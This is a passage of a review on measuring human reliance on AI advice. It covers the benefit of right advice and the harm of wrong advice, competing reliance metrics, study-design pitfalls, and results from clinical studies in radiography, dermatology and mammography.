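Schemmer and colleagues add that people can learn to recognise an AI's errors only if the errors follow a pattern. If the errors are random, they argue, people should always follow an AI that is more accurate than they are and never follow one that is less accurate. This claim is too strong, because people can sometimes check the answer itself. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers less often than right ones even though the AI's errors were random.

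### Can reliance and accuracy move apart?

Schoeffer and colleagues object that researchers often treat reliance and decision quality as though they were the same thing. They describe an AI that is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions and people who accept half of its recommendations at random, which makes them 50% accurate. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%:

| | Accept | Final accuracy | Accuracy when AI is right (q1) | Accuracy when AI is wrong (q0) |
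|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First explanation | 30% | 60% | 43% | 100% |
| Second explanation | 90% | 60% | 86% | 0% |

With the first explanation, people reject every wrong recommendation but also many right ones. With the second, they accept every wrong recommendation and reject only a few right ones. The explanations would look equally good if judged only by accuracy, and the acceptance rate alone would show that they have opposite effects but not which is better.

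More reliance can also raise accuracy without any improvement in judgment. If the people in this example still chose at random which recommendations to accept, but accepted 90% instead of 50%, their accuracy would rise to 66%. So higher average accuracy alone is weak evidence that an explanation helped people judge an AI.

The objection is much weaker against studies that report results separately for right and wrong advice, because the last two columns show the difference immediately. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer not to ask for a first answer, partly because many real decisions don't include one. Researchers can measure q1 and q0 without a first answer, but they can then only infer relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from a separate group.

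Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure of the quality of reliance. People who accept a given share of recommendations can reach a range of accuracies, depending on which ones they accept. The measure is 1 at the top of this range and 0 at the bottom, so it is 1 for the first explanation and 0 for the second.

This score can be used to compare people who accept the same share of advice. Otherwise it can mislead, because people who choose at random score 0.7 if they accept 10% of this AI's recommendations, 0.5 if they accept half and 0.3 if they accept 90%. None of them distinguishes right advice from wrong, and d′ calculated from how often they accept each would be 0 in every case.

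### Was following the wrong advice a mistake?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a different objection, that the usual measures can count a sensible choice as over-reliance. A person who is 60% sure of an answer and knows that the AI is right 90% of the time on similar cases should follow the AI, but the measures will record over-reliance in the one case in ten where the AI is wrong.

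They also point out that the usual measures can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers have split such results by whether the AI was right, they have often found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person relies on the AI too much.

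Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both answers and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The person over-relies if they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they choose it less often.

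Researchers divide the gap between a person's performance and an ideal decision-maker's into two losses. To separate them, they imagine a second decision-maker who sides with the AI exactly as often as the person does, but always on the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is the gap between the ideal decision-maker and this second one, and it comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the second decision-maker and the person, and it comes from siding with the AI on the wrong cases.

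Berger and colleagues' pooled figures can serve as an illustration, with an ideal decision-maker who always knows which answer is right:

| Decision-maker | Sides with AI, out of 34 disagreements | Correct, out of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 21 | 90.0 |
| As willing as real people, but always on the best cases | 9.7 | 78.7 |
| Real people | 9.7 | 73.5 |

Real people fall 16.5 cases short of the ideal. Of these, 11.3 are reliance loss, because people sided with the AI too rarely, and 5.2 are discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that a team could gain over the better of the person and the AI alone. The AI alone gets 77 cases right, so that maximum is 13 cases, which makes the reliance loss 0.87 and the discrimination loss 0.40.

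Guo and colleagues found the opposite balance when they reanalysed answers to the law-school admission questions in the experiments of Bansal, Wu and colleagues. People sided with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their shortfall, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good unless it also helped them choose when to trust it.

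In the hotel-review study where the AI was 87% accurate, even Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would barely have outperformed the AI. People did better when they saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, and the difference came from discrimination loss, which was lower among people who saw the AI's accuracy.

The size of each loss depends on what the ideal decision-maker can know. Researchers observe most cases only once or a few times, so they cannot tell how likely the AI was to be right on a particular case. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed outcomes as predictable, which sets the highest possible standard. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together to set a lower standard.

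They also acknowledge that most attempts to reduce one loss will affect the other. In a study of rearrest predictions, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues are right that following wrong advice can be reasonable, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the person, but it doesn't change how harm is measured. A patient who receives the wrong diagnosis because a doctor sensibly followed a usually reliable AI is still worse off than if the doctor had worked alone. Relative self-reliance and H show how often this happens, and Guo and colleagues' losses help show whether a better decision was possible.

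### How consistent are the measures in use?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance, and found no agreed method. Ten looked only at whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third approach, which measures whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

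The three approaches classify the same behaviour differently. When a person starts with a wrong answer and adopts right advice, this is "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. When the person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the first approach counts this as over-reliance, the second does not count it, and the third calls it "detrimental reliance".

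Researchers also disagree about what over-reliance means for a person's behaviour as a whole. Schoeffer and colleagues say people over-rely when they accept a larger share of the AI's recommendations than the share that is right. By that definition, someone who accepts seven of ten recommendations, when seven of the ten are right, is not over-relying, even if they accept all three wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues would count each of those three that led the person to change a right answer as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues would compare the person's overall willingness to accept advice with that of an ideal decision-maker.

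The 22 experiments also differ in what they report. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Readers of such a study cannot tell whether people became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just more sceptical. Ten experiments reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance.

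Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reviewed the formulas used to measure reliance and argue that several popular ones measure agreement instead. The most common is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, which includes decisions people would have made without it. They applied a range of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on the quality of those decisions varied widely.

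They also criticise Guo and colleagues for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. This criticism seems mistaken, because someone who accepts wrong advice when they should have kept their own answer scores worse, and the difference appears as reliance loss or discrimination loss.

Their criticism of Schemmer and colleagues' rates is stronger. Each rate uses only some of a person's decisions, which makes it less precise. In the hotel-review experiment, participants saw eight reviews with right advice and eight with wrong advice, and their first answers were right a little more than half the time. A person's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance therefore each depended on only about four decisions.

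Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues prefer measures that divide by all decisions. These are more precise, but they change with the AI's error rate even if people respond to advice in the same way. If the AI in Berger and colleagues' data had been wrong half as often on the same kinds of cases, the loss to wrong advice would have fallen from 2.6 to 1.3 per 100 cases, while relative self-reliance would have stayed at 80%.

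Researchers can avoid most of these disputes by publishing how many decisions fell into each of the eight combinations. Readers could then calculate accuracy, agreement, both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates, d′ and c. Only Guo and colleagues' losses would also require an estimate of how well anyone could have known, case by case, whether to trust the person or the AI.

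## What must a study do to measure benefit and harm fairly?

A common mistake in measuring benefit and harm is to leave out unaided accuracy and compare assisted accuracy on AI-right cases with assisted accuracy on AI-wrong cases. In the 100-case table from the opening section, those figures are 92% and 35%. The gap of 57 percentage points makes wrong advice look disastrous, but people working alone also did 45 points worse on the AI-wrong cases, because those cases were harder. The gap is the sum of three parts:

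q1 − q0 = (p1 − p0) + B + H = 45 + 7 + 5

Only the 7 and the 5 are effects of the advice. The two groups of cases differ in difficulty as well as in the advice people receive, so the raw gap mixes the effects of both. Statisticians call this confounding.

The questions an AI gets wrong can be much harder for people than the ones it gets right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI model GPT-5-mini and people recruited online on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority answer was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. These figures imply that, before people saw any advice, their majority answer was right on about 60% of the questions the AI got right and 29% of those it got wrong.

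The same study shows why the baseline matters. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, people could see its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's top answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong. Only the first gain was statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to over-reliance. But accuracy still rose when the AI was wrong, so the smaller gain is not evidence of harm. Judging by the reported p-values, the true change on those questions could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 14, and the difference between the two gains may also be due to chance.

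### Random errors or natural errors?

Researchers can remove the difference in difficulty by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice, as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles. This makes the study less realistic, because it measures the harm of wrong advice on typical cases, while a real AI makes its mistakes on particular kinds of cases.

In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people working alone got 69% of all cases right but only about 57% of the cases the AI got wrong. If wrong advice made them give up a right answer 20% of the time, random errors would lower their accuracy by about 14 points and natural errors by about 11. Random errors could also understate the harm, because a real AI's mistakes may be more convincing than invented ones and so make people give up right answers more often.

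Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, randomised only part of the advice. Participants used a sliding scale to answer questions such as whether a post was sarcastic. The advice started as the average answer of about 50 earlier participants. For each new participant, the researchers left this average unchanged half the time, moved it a fifth of the scale towards the correct end a quarter of the time, and moved it equally far the other way a quarter of the time. A shift of that size can turn right advice into wrong only if the earlier average was near the middle of the scale, so wrong advice still fell mainly on hard questions. But on those questions, some participants got right advice and others got wrong advice, which allows a fair comparison.

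Researchers who use a real model's natural errors don't have to guess what its mistakes look like, but they must measure p1 and p0 separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 15 used a real AI and 7 simulated one.

### Should people answer before they see the advice?

In a sequential design, people answer both before and after seeing the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues' participants did. In a concurrent design, the advice is available from the start, so researchers have to measure unaided accuracy separately. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, so some used both.

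The drawback of a sequential design is that asking for a first answer can change how people use the advice. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. Some had no AI, some could consult ChatGPT from the start, and some were invited to answer first and could then consult it. ChatGPT's answers were always right.

| | People | Correct | ChatGPT prompts used per person |
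|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33.0% | – |
| Concurrent | 41 | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Sequential | 39 | 66.7% | 1.33 |

The benefit was about 16 points with the concurrent design and 34 with the sequential one. The difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so its size is uncertain. People in the sequential group also consulted ChatGPT about twice as much, so they may have done better because they used it more, not because they judged its answers more carefully. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not measure harm.

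The order of steps can also make people use advice less. Kokje (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored right advice more often (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*). To learn how a tool will perform, researchers should therefore show the advice at the same point as the real tool does. If that means a concurrent design, a group without AI can provide the baseline.

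### How often should the AI be wrong?

Many experimenters make the AI wrong far more often than a useful product would be, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. This gives them more data on cases where the AI is wrong, and they can then combine B and H using the real error rate. Like the break-even rate, this calculation is valid only if people respond to advice the same way at the experiment's error rate as at the real one.

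The kind of mistake may also matter. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how many errors participants saw and whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks. The researchers predicted that people would use the AI less after more errors, and less after errors on easy tasks than on hard ones, because an error on an easy task is more surprising. If they are right, an experimenter who plants obvious mistakes could make people unusually wary of the less obvious ones.

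It is harder for participants to learn how often the advice is wrong if they get no feedback, so their behaviour stays steadier during the experiment. But they also can't learn from their mistakes, as people in a real job may be able to. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback and told participants that the advice was 80% accurate, when its expected accuracy was between 73% and 81% depending on the task.

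### How many decisions are enough?

When the AI has a realistic error rate, most decisions in a study provide no information about harm. Suppose one group makes 1,000 decisions alone and another makes 1,000 with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. Each group then makes only 50 decisions on cases the AI gets wrong. The table gives 95% margins of error for this and other error rates, using the accuracies from the 100-case table.

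| AI error rate | AI-wrong decisions per group | Margin for B | Margin for H | Decisions per group for a 5-point margin on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | ±4 | ±6 | 1,400 |
| 20% | 200 | ±3 | ±9 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 50 | ±3 | ±19 | 14,400 |
| 1% | 10 | ±3 | ±42 | 72,000 |

At a 5% error rate, a true harm of 5 points could easily appear as a harm of 24 points or a gain of 14. The catch rate alone would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Such a study could report a clear benefit and "no significant harm" even if the harm were several times larger than the benefit.

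Testing the same people with and without the AI narrows the margin of error, because differences in skill between groups no longer matter. If people answer each case before and after the advice, the uncertainty comes only from answers that change. If 5% of answers on AI-wrong cases change from right to wrong and none change the other way, the margin for H with 50 decisions is about 6 points instead of 19. However, people may remember their first answer and stick to it. Researchers can avoid repeating cases by having each person judge half of them with the AI and half without, and swapping the halves for other people. Even then, habits people pick up while using the AI may carry over to the cases they judge alone.

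These margins assume the decisions are independent, which they rarely are. If ten people judge the same 100 cases and the AI is wrong on five, that gives 50 AI-wrong decisions but only five AI errors. One unusually obvious error would raise the catch rate for all ten people. If decisions on the same case have a correlation of 0.3, the 50 decisions carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the margin for a catch rate near 50% grows from 14 points to 27. Decisions by the same person are also correlated, which widens the margin further.

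Large datasets can have the same weakness. The beer-review data used by Berger and colleagues contain 4,650 decisions by 92 people, but only 50 different reviews. With an AI that is 84% accurate, about 740 of those decisions involve wrong advice, and they all concern the same eight or so reviews. Adding participants would show more precisely how people respond to those eight mistakes, but not how they would respond to others.

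### What if the correct answer is disputed?

Mistakes in the answer key can look like harm from wrong advice. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no cases, and the key is wrong on a random 3%. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would appear wrong on 77, but it would actually be right on about 28 of them. People who followed its advice on those 28 would seem to have been misled. If right advice raised accuracy by 7 points and wrong advice did no harm, the study would still show wrong advice lowering accuracy by about 2.6 points.

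Errors in the answer key matter more as AI improves. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, only 24 of the 218 cases that the same flawed key counts as AI-wrong would actually be AI-right. If the key contains the same mistakes as the AI's advice, the study instead counts those cases as AI-right and credits people for following bad advice.

Researchers can check the answer key by asking several experts to judge each case where the AI was marked wrong, without telling them what the AI said, or by waiting for a later outcome such as a biopsy result. Dropping every disputed case is simpler, but it leaves an easier set of cases and may remove the ones where people most need help.

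### What if the advice is only partly right?

Advice often includes evidence or reasons as well as an answer. An AI might find the right paragraph in a long contract and misread it, or give the right answer for a bad reason. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that separates whether an AI's prediction is correct from whether its explanation is correct. Applying this distinction to B and H gives four groups of cases instead of two, each with its own unaided baseline.

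H can then be negative, because a wrong answer with useful evidence can leave people better off than no advice. Xu and colleagues found wrong answers like this, which were almost right and easy to correct, but also others that distracted people who might have reasoned their way to the right answer. An average over both types can be close to zero even if each has a large effect. Measuring the two types separately requires more data, since the 50 AI-wrong decisions in the earlier example would be split again.

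*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly separates decisions from reasons in everyday dilemmas, which may have no correct answer. The researchers built three AI advisors for each participant. One matched both the decision the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants chose which advisor they would rather ask, and whether they would let it draft messages or act for them. This measures preferences for advisors, not benefit or harm, but experimenters could vary answers and evidence in the same way on questions with known answers.

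### What if only some outcomes are observed?

Outside the laboratory, a decision can determine whether anyone finds out if it was right. If a judge releases an arrestee without bail, the court can later see whether they are arrested again, but if the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the arrestee would have offended after release without it, and as a false positive otherwise. If someone released without cash bail then offends, the decision is a false negative. Records can reveal false negatives but not false positives, because no one can observe what an arrestee given cash bail would have done without it. The paper shows how to compare decisions with and without AI despite this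 problem.

Their method is to choose at random, case by case, whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The share of arrestees who would not offend if released is then the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people is either released, which the records show, or unnecessarily given cash bail. Any fall in correct releases must therefore be matched by an equal rise in false positives. In this made-up example, the AI reduces mistakes by one per 100 cases, although the total number of mistakes is unknown:

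| Out of 100 arrestees | Judge alone | Judge with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 55 | 53 | −2 |
| Released, offended (false negative) | 15 | 12 | −3 |
| Cash bail, would not have offended (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | +2 |
| All mistakes | Unknown | Unknown | −1 |

If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the change in total loss is the change in false negatives minus ℓ times the change in correct releases.

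The method depends on several assumptions:

- Whether the judge sees the recommendation is random, or as good as random once recorded facts about the case are taken into account, and every case could have gone either way.
- The recommendation affects the arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told the arrestee about the recommendation and that changed what they did.
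- Recommendations in earlier cases don't affect later decisions. A judge who learned from the AI and applied the lesson to cases without it would make the AI's effect look smaller.

Researchers can use the method without knowing everything that influenced the judge, such as how an arrestee behaved in court. But the method scores every decision by what would have happened if the arrestee had been released without bail. Imposing cash bail on someone who would offend with or without it therefore counts as correct, even though the bail didn't prevent the offense.

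Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. Further rules turn the scores into a recommendation. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judges had not seen it and 75.5% when they had, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the advice. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change overall mistakes, false negatives or false positives for any of the three risks. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

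Nobody in the trial followed the tool automatically, so its accuracy alone can only be given as a range. The records show who was right when the tool recommended bail and the judge released the person, but not when the tool recommended release and the judge required bail. Among judges who saw the recommendation, the second kind of disagreement occurred in 7.4% of cases. Each of these cases could count for or against the tool, so the range for the difference in error rates is at most about 15 percentage points wide.

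Even so, the tool alone would clearly have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. The judges alone did better than the tool alone if unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the range was too wide to tell which was better. Llama 3, a language model given the same information as the tool, also recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges required it.

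Ben-Michael and colleagues split some results by what the tool recommended, but not by whether it was right. Their reasoning can also support that second split. When the tool wrongly recommends bail, the judge's correct decisions are releases, which the records show. When it wrongly recommends release, the records don't show the judge's correct decisions, but any change in their number is equal and opposite to the change in false negatives. Adding the two changes gives the total loss from wrong advice, e × H, and the same steps for right advice give the total gain, (1 − e) × B. The trial could therefore show whether a null average effect combines a gain and a loss of equal size. It could not give B and H themselves without further assumptions, because the tool's error rate e is also known only within a range.

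## How much do clinicians gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice?

Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have printed an automatic interpretation next to the trace for decades. In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003), trainee doctors read electrocardiograms with and without this interpretation. When the computer was right, its advice raised their accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. The benefit was 15 percentage points and the harm about 8, which gives a break-even error rate of 64%.

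*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports the same pattern in a later electrocardiogram study. A single correct suggestion raised accuracy, and a single incorrect one lowered it substantially. Readers' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy.

Many medical studies since then have reported separate results for right and wrong advice, but few also measured unaided accuracy on the same two groups of cases, which is needed to calculate B, H and the break-even rate.

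### Two studies with a full baseline

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant looked for abnormalities such as fractures in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They answered first without help, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally after seeing the AI's verdict and confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was wrong on 9 of these 21 hospital examinations (43%).

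In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI. The researchers made the advice wrong on 5 of the images (21%). They published counts for all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer, so the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice can be calculated directly.

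| | AI right: alone → with AI | AI wrong: alone → with AI | B | H | Break-even | Actual e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography, everyone | 49.2% → 62.6% | 62.3% → 57.5% | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% | 43% |
| Radiography, students | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% | 43% |
| Radiography, qualified | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% | 43% |
| Dermatology | 67.3% → 70.5% | 51.0% → 43.9% | 3.1 | 7.1 | 31% | 21% |

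Advice raised average accuracy in both studies. The radiographers improved from 52.2% to 60.6%, which was also higher than the AI's 57.1%, while the dermatologists gained only one percentage point.

The radiography figures probably overstate the gain and understate the loss. Participants first judged single images, but after seeing the AI's verdict they judged whole examinations of two or more images. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so participants who correctly saw nothing in another view could have lost marks on their first answers. They also gave an answer after seeing all the images but before seeing the verdict, which Rainey and colleagues left out of their analysis.

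The heatmap results don't have this problem, because participants judged the same single image before and after seeing the heatmap. Accuracy stayed at 49.2% when the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 58.8% when the AI was wrong, so the heatmap by itself did some harm and had no measurable benefit.

The radiography study was also small. Its estimate of harm is based on 92 final answers, and only the gain from right advice was statistically significant. Many participants took part on their phones, which may help explain why their unaided accuracy was close to chance.

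The dermatologists' problem was mostly under-reliance. In 1,384 decisions, they began with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, but they corrected themselves in only 139 (10%). They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. Accepting all its advice would have raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%.

The dermatologists also gave up 82 (14%) of the 569 right answers that the AI contradicted. By this measure, they were slightly more likely to adopt wrong advice than right advice. Küper and colleagues nevertheless report that the dermatologists could distinguish right advice from wrong, because on average they moved their ratings further towards right advice.

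The scoring may explain the conflict. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and any rating from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who rated a benign lesion 35 would become wrong by moving to 45, but one who rated a malignant lesion 35 would have to move past 60 to become right. Small shifts towards the AI's advice could therefore turn right answers wrong more easily than wrong answers right, although a wrong answer in the middle of the scale also needed only a small shift to become right.

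With these responses, the dermatologists could not have achieved complementarity at any AI error rate. They would have beaten the AI alone only if the AI were wrong on more than 40% of cases, and its advice would have helped them only if it were wrong on fewer than 31%.

### Large gaps without a full baseline

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) using the standard BI-RADS categories. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

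| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The results therefore don't show how much of each gap is harm from wrong advice.

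For the least experienced radiologists, a good part of the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice may come from the benefit of right advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they had read mammograms for an average of five months, and the most experienced for almost eleven years. With right suggestions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. They would probably not have been so close without help, so the novices probably gained a lot from right advice and also lost a lot to wrong advice.

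Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' accuracy without AI but did not split this baseline by right and wrong AI advice. Clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each saw nine cases, two of them without AI, according to McKnight's Senior Living. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, their accuracy without AI was 73%, and three of the cases with AI came with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

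*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. Accuracy did not recover when explanations made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some explanations that highlighted low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

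These two effects only approximate B and H. A standard model is sometimes wrong, so the 4.4 points may include some harm. The baseline also comes from a separate pair of cases, so it doesn't measure how well clinicians would have done alone on the cases with biased predictions.

In a small study by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, 21 clinicians decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each reviewed two cases with an AI tool and two without. With the tool, their accuracy was 62.5% when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Without the tool, their overall accuracy was 66.7%, higher than either figure.

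The tool was wrong on two of the eight cases, and Leroy and colleagues give unaided results for only one of them. On that case, three of six clinicians were right without the tool and two of six with it. The child's record contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. If everyone working alone got the other AI-wrong case right, the totals imply that they got at least 63% of the AI-right cases right, so there is no sign that right advice helped. Only 10 decisions were made under wrong advice, which is too few to estimate the size of the harm.

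AI can also give wrong advice by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used AI.

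This comparison uses the right baseline for measuring harm, and the harm is about 32 points. Neither account includes the corresponding gain on cancers that the AI flagged, so we can't calculate a break-even rate. The researchers also chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

### Flawed advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a full written argument for a diagnosis, which may be harder to check, and to benefit from, than a mark on an image. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the dermatologists, these physicians missed most of the possible gain.

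Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either error-free advice from a language model or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases. The physicians could consult the advice as they wished, and all had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Sánchez reports that those given the flawed advice still reasoned less accurately than those given error-free advice.

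On the three altered cases, one group saw right advice and the other saw wrong advice, so the difference between the groups measures B + H. The trial had no group without AI, so B and H can't be separated. The difference is still a cleaner estimate than the mammogram gaps because both groups saw the same cases.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested similar advice with 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each person accepted or rejected 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong, and learned after each one whether it had been right. The clinicians accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones.

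Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in right ones, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for unaided answers, so their results don't show how much harm the wrong recommendations did. Participants could also reject a recommendation without offering a better one, so the rejection rate is not a strict catch rate.

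Researchers have begun to test AI advice in settings other than written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that made suggestions while physicians were talking to a simulated patient, and reported signs of over-reliance.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

In several of these studies, less experienced clinicians did worse than more experienced ones when the advice was wrong. In radiography, students lost 9.6 points with wrong advice and qualified staff lost 4.3. The least experienced mammogram readers caught 20% of the AI's errors, and the most experienced caught 46%. In the autism study, when the tool was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

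Each comparison is weaker than it looks. The difference in harm between the two groups of radiographers has a standard error of roughly 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The autism result is based on only ten decisions. The experienced mammogram readers may have caught more errors simply because they were better at reading mammograms, and they might have lost as much accuracy, compared with working alone, as the less experienced readers did.

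The evidence is firmer that experience affects how willing clinicians are to take advice. Among the 223 dermatologists, those with more years of practice trusted the AI less. They were less likely to give up a right answer after wrong advice, but also less likely to correct a wrong answer after right advice. The net gain in accuracy did not differ significantly between those with up to five years of experience (0.7 points) and the rest (1.1 points).

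This pattern can reconcile the studies above with *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which found that experience predicted little about who gained from AI. In that study, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without AI predictions. The researchers measured each estimate's distance from a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted any reduction in that distance as a gain from AI.

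AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not reliably predict who gained, either separately or together. But Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI. If experienced radiologists gain less from right predictions and lose less from wrong ones, AI's overall effect on them may be similar to its effect on other radiologists.

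Radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. Yu and colleagues show that measuring skill and gain on the same cases can create a false relationship between the two. A radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on them the second time, with or without help, so AI will appear to have helped a weak performer. Good luck has the opposite effect. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain significantly more when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Any study that reports larger gains for weaker clinicians needs to rule out this effect.

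The size of the AI's error was a much better predictor. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference probability, radiologists' estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates got worse by an average of 16.8 points. One error that large therefore offset the gains from about 25 good predictions. Such errors were rare, with 371 observations compared with 176,130 for predictions within 20 points.

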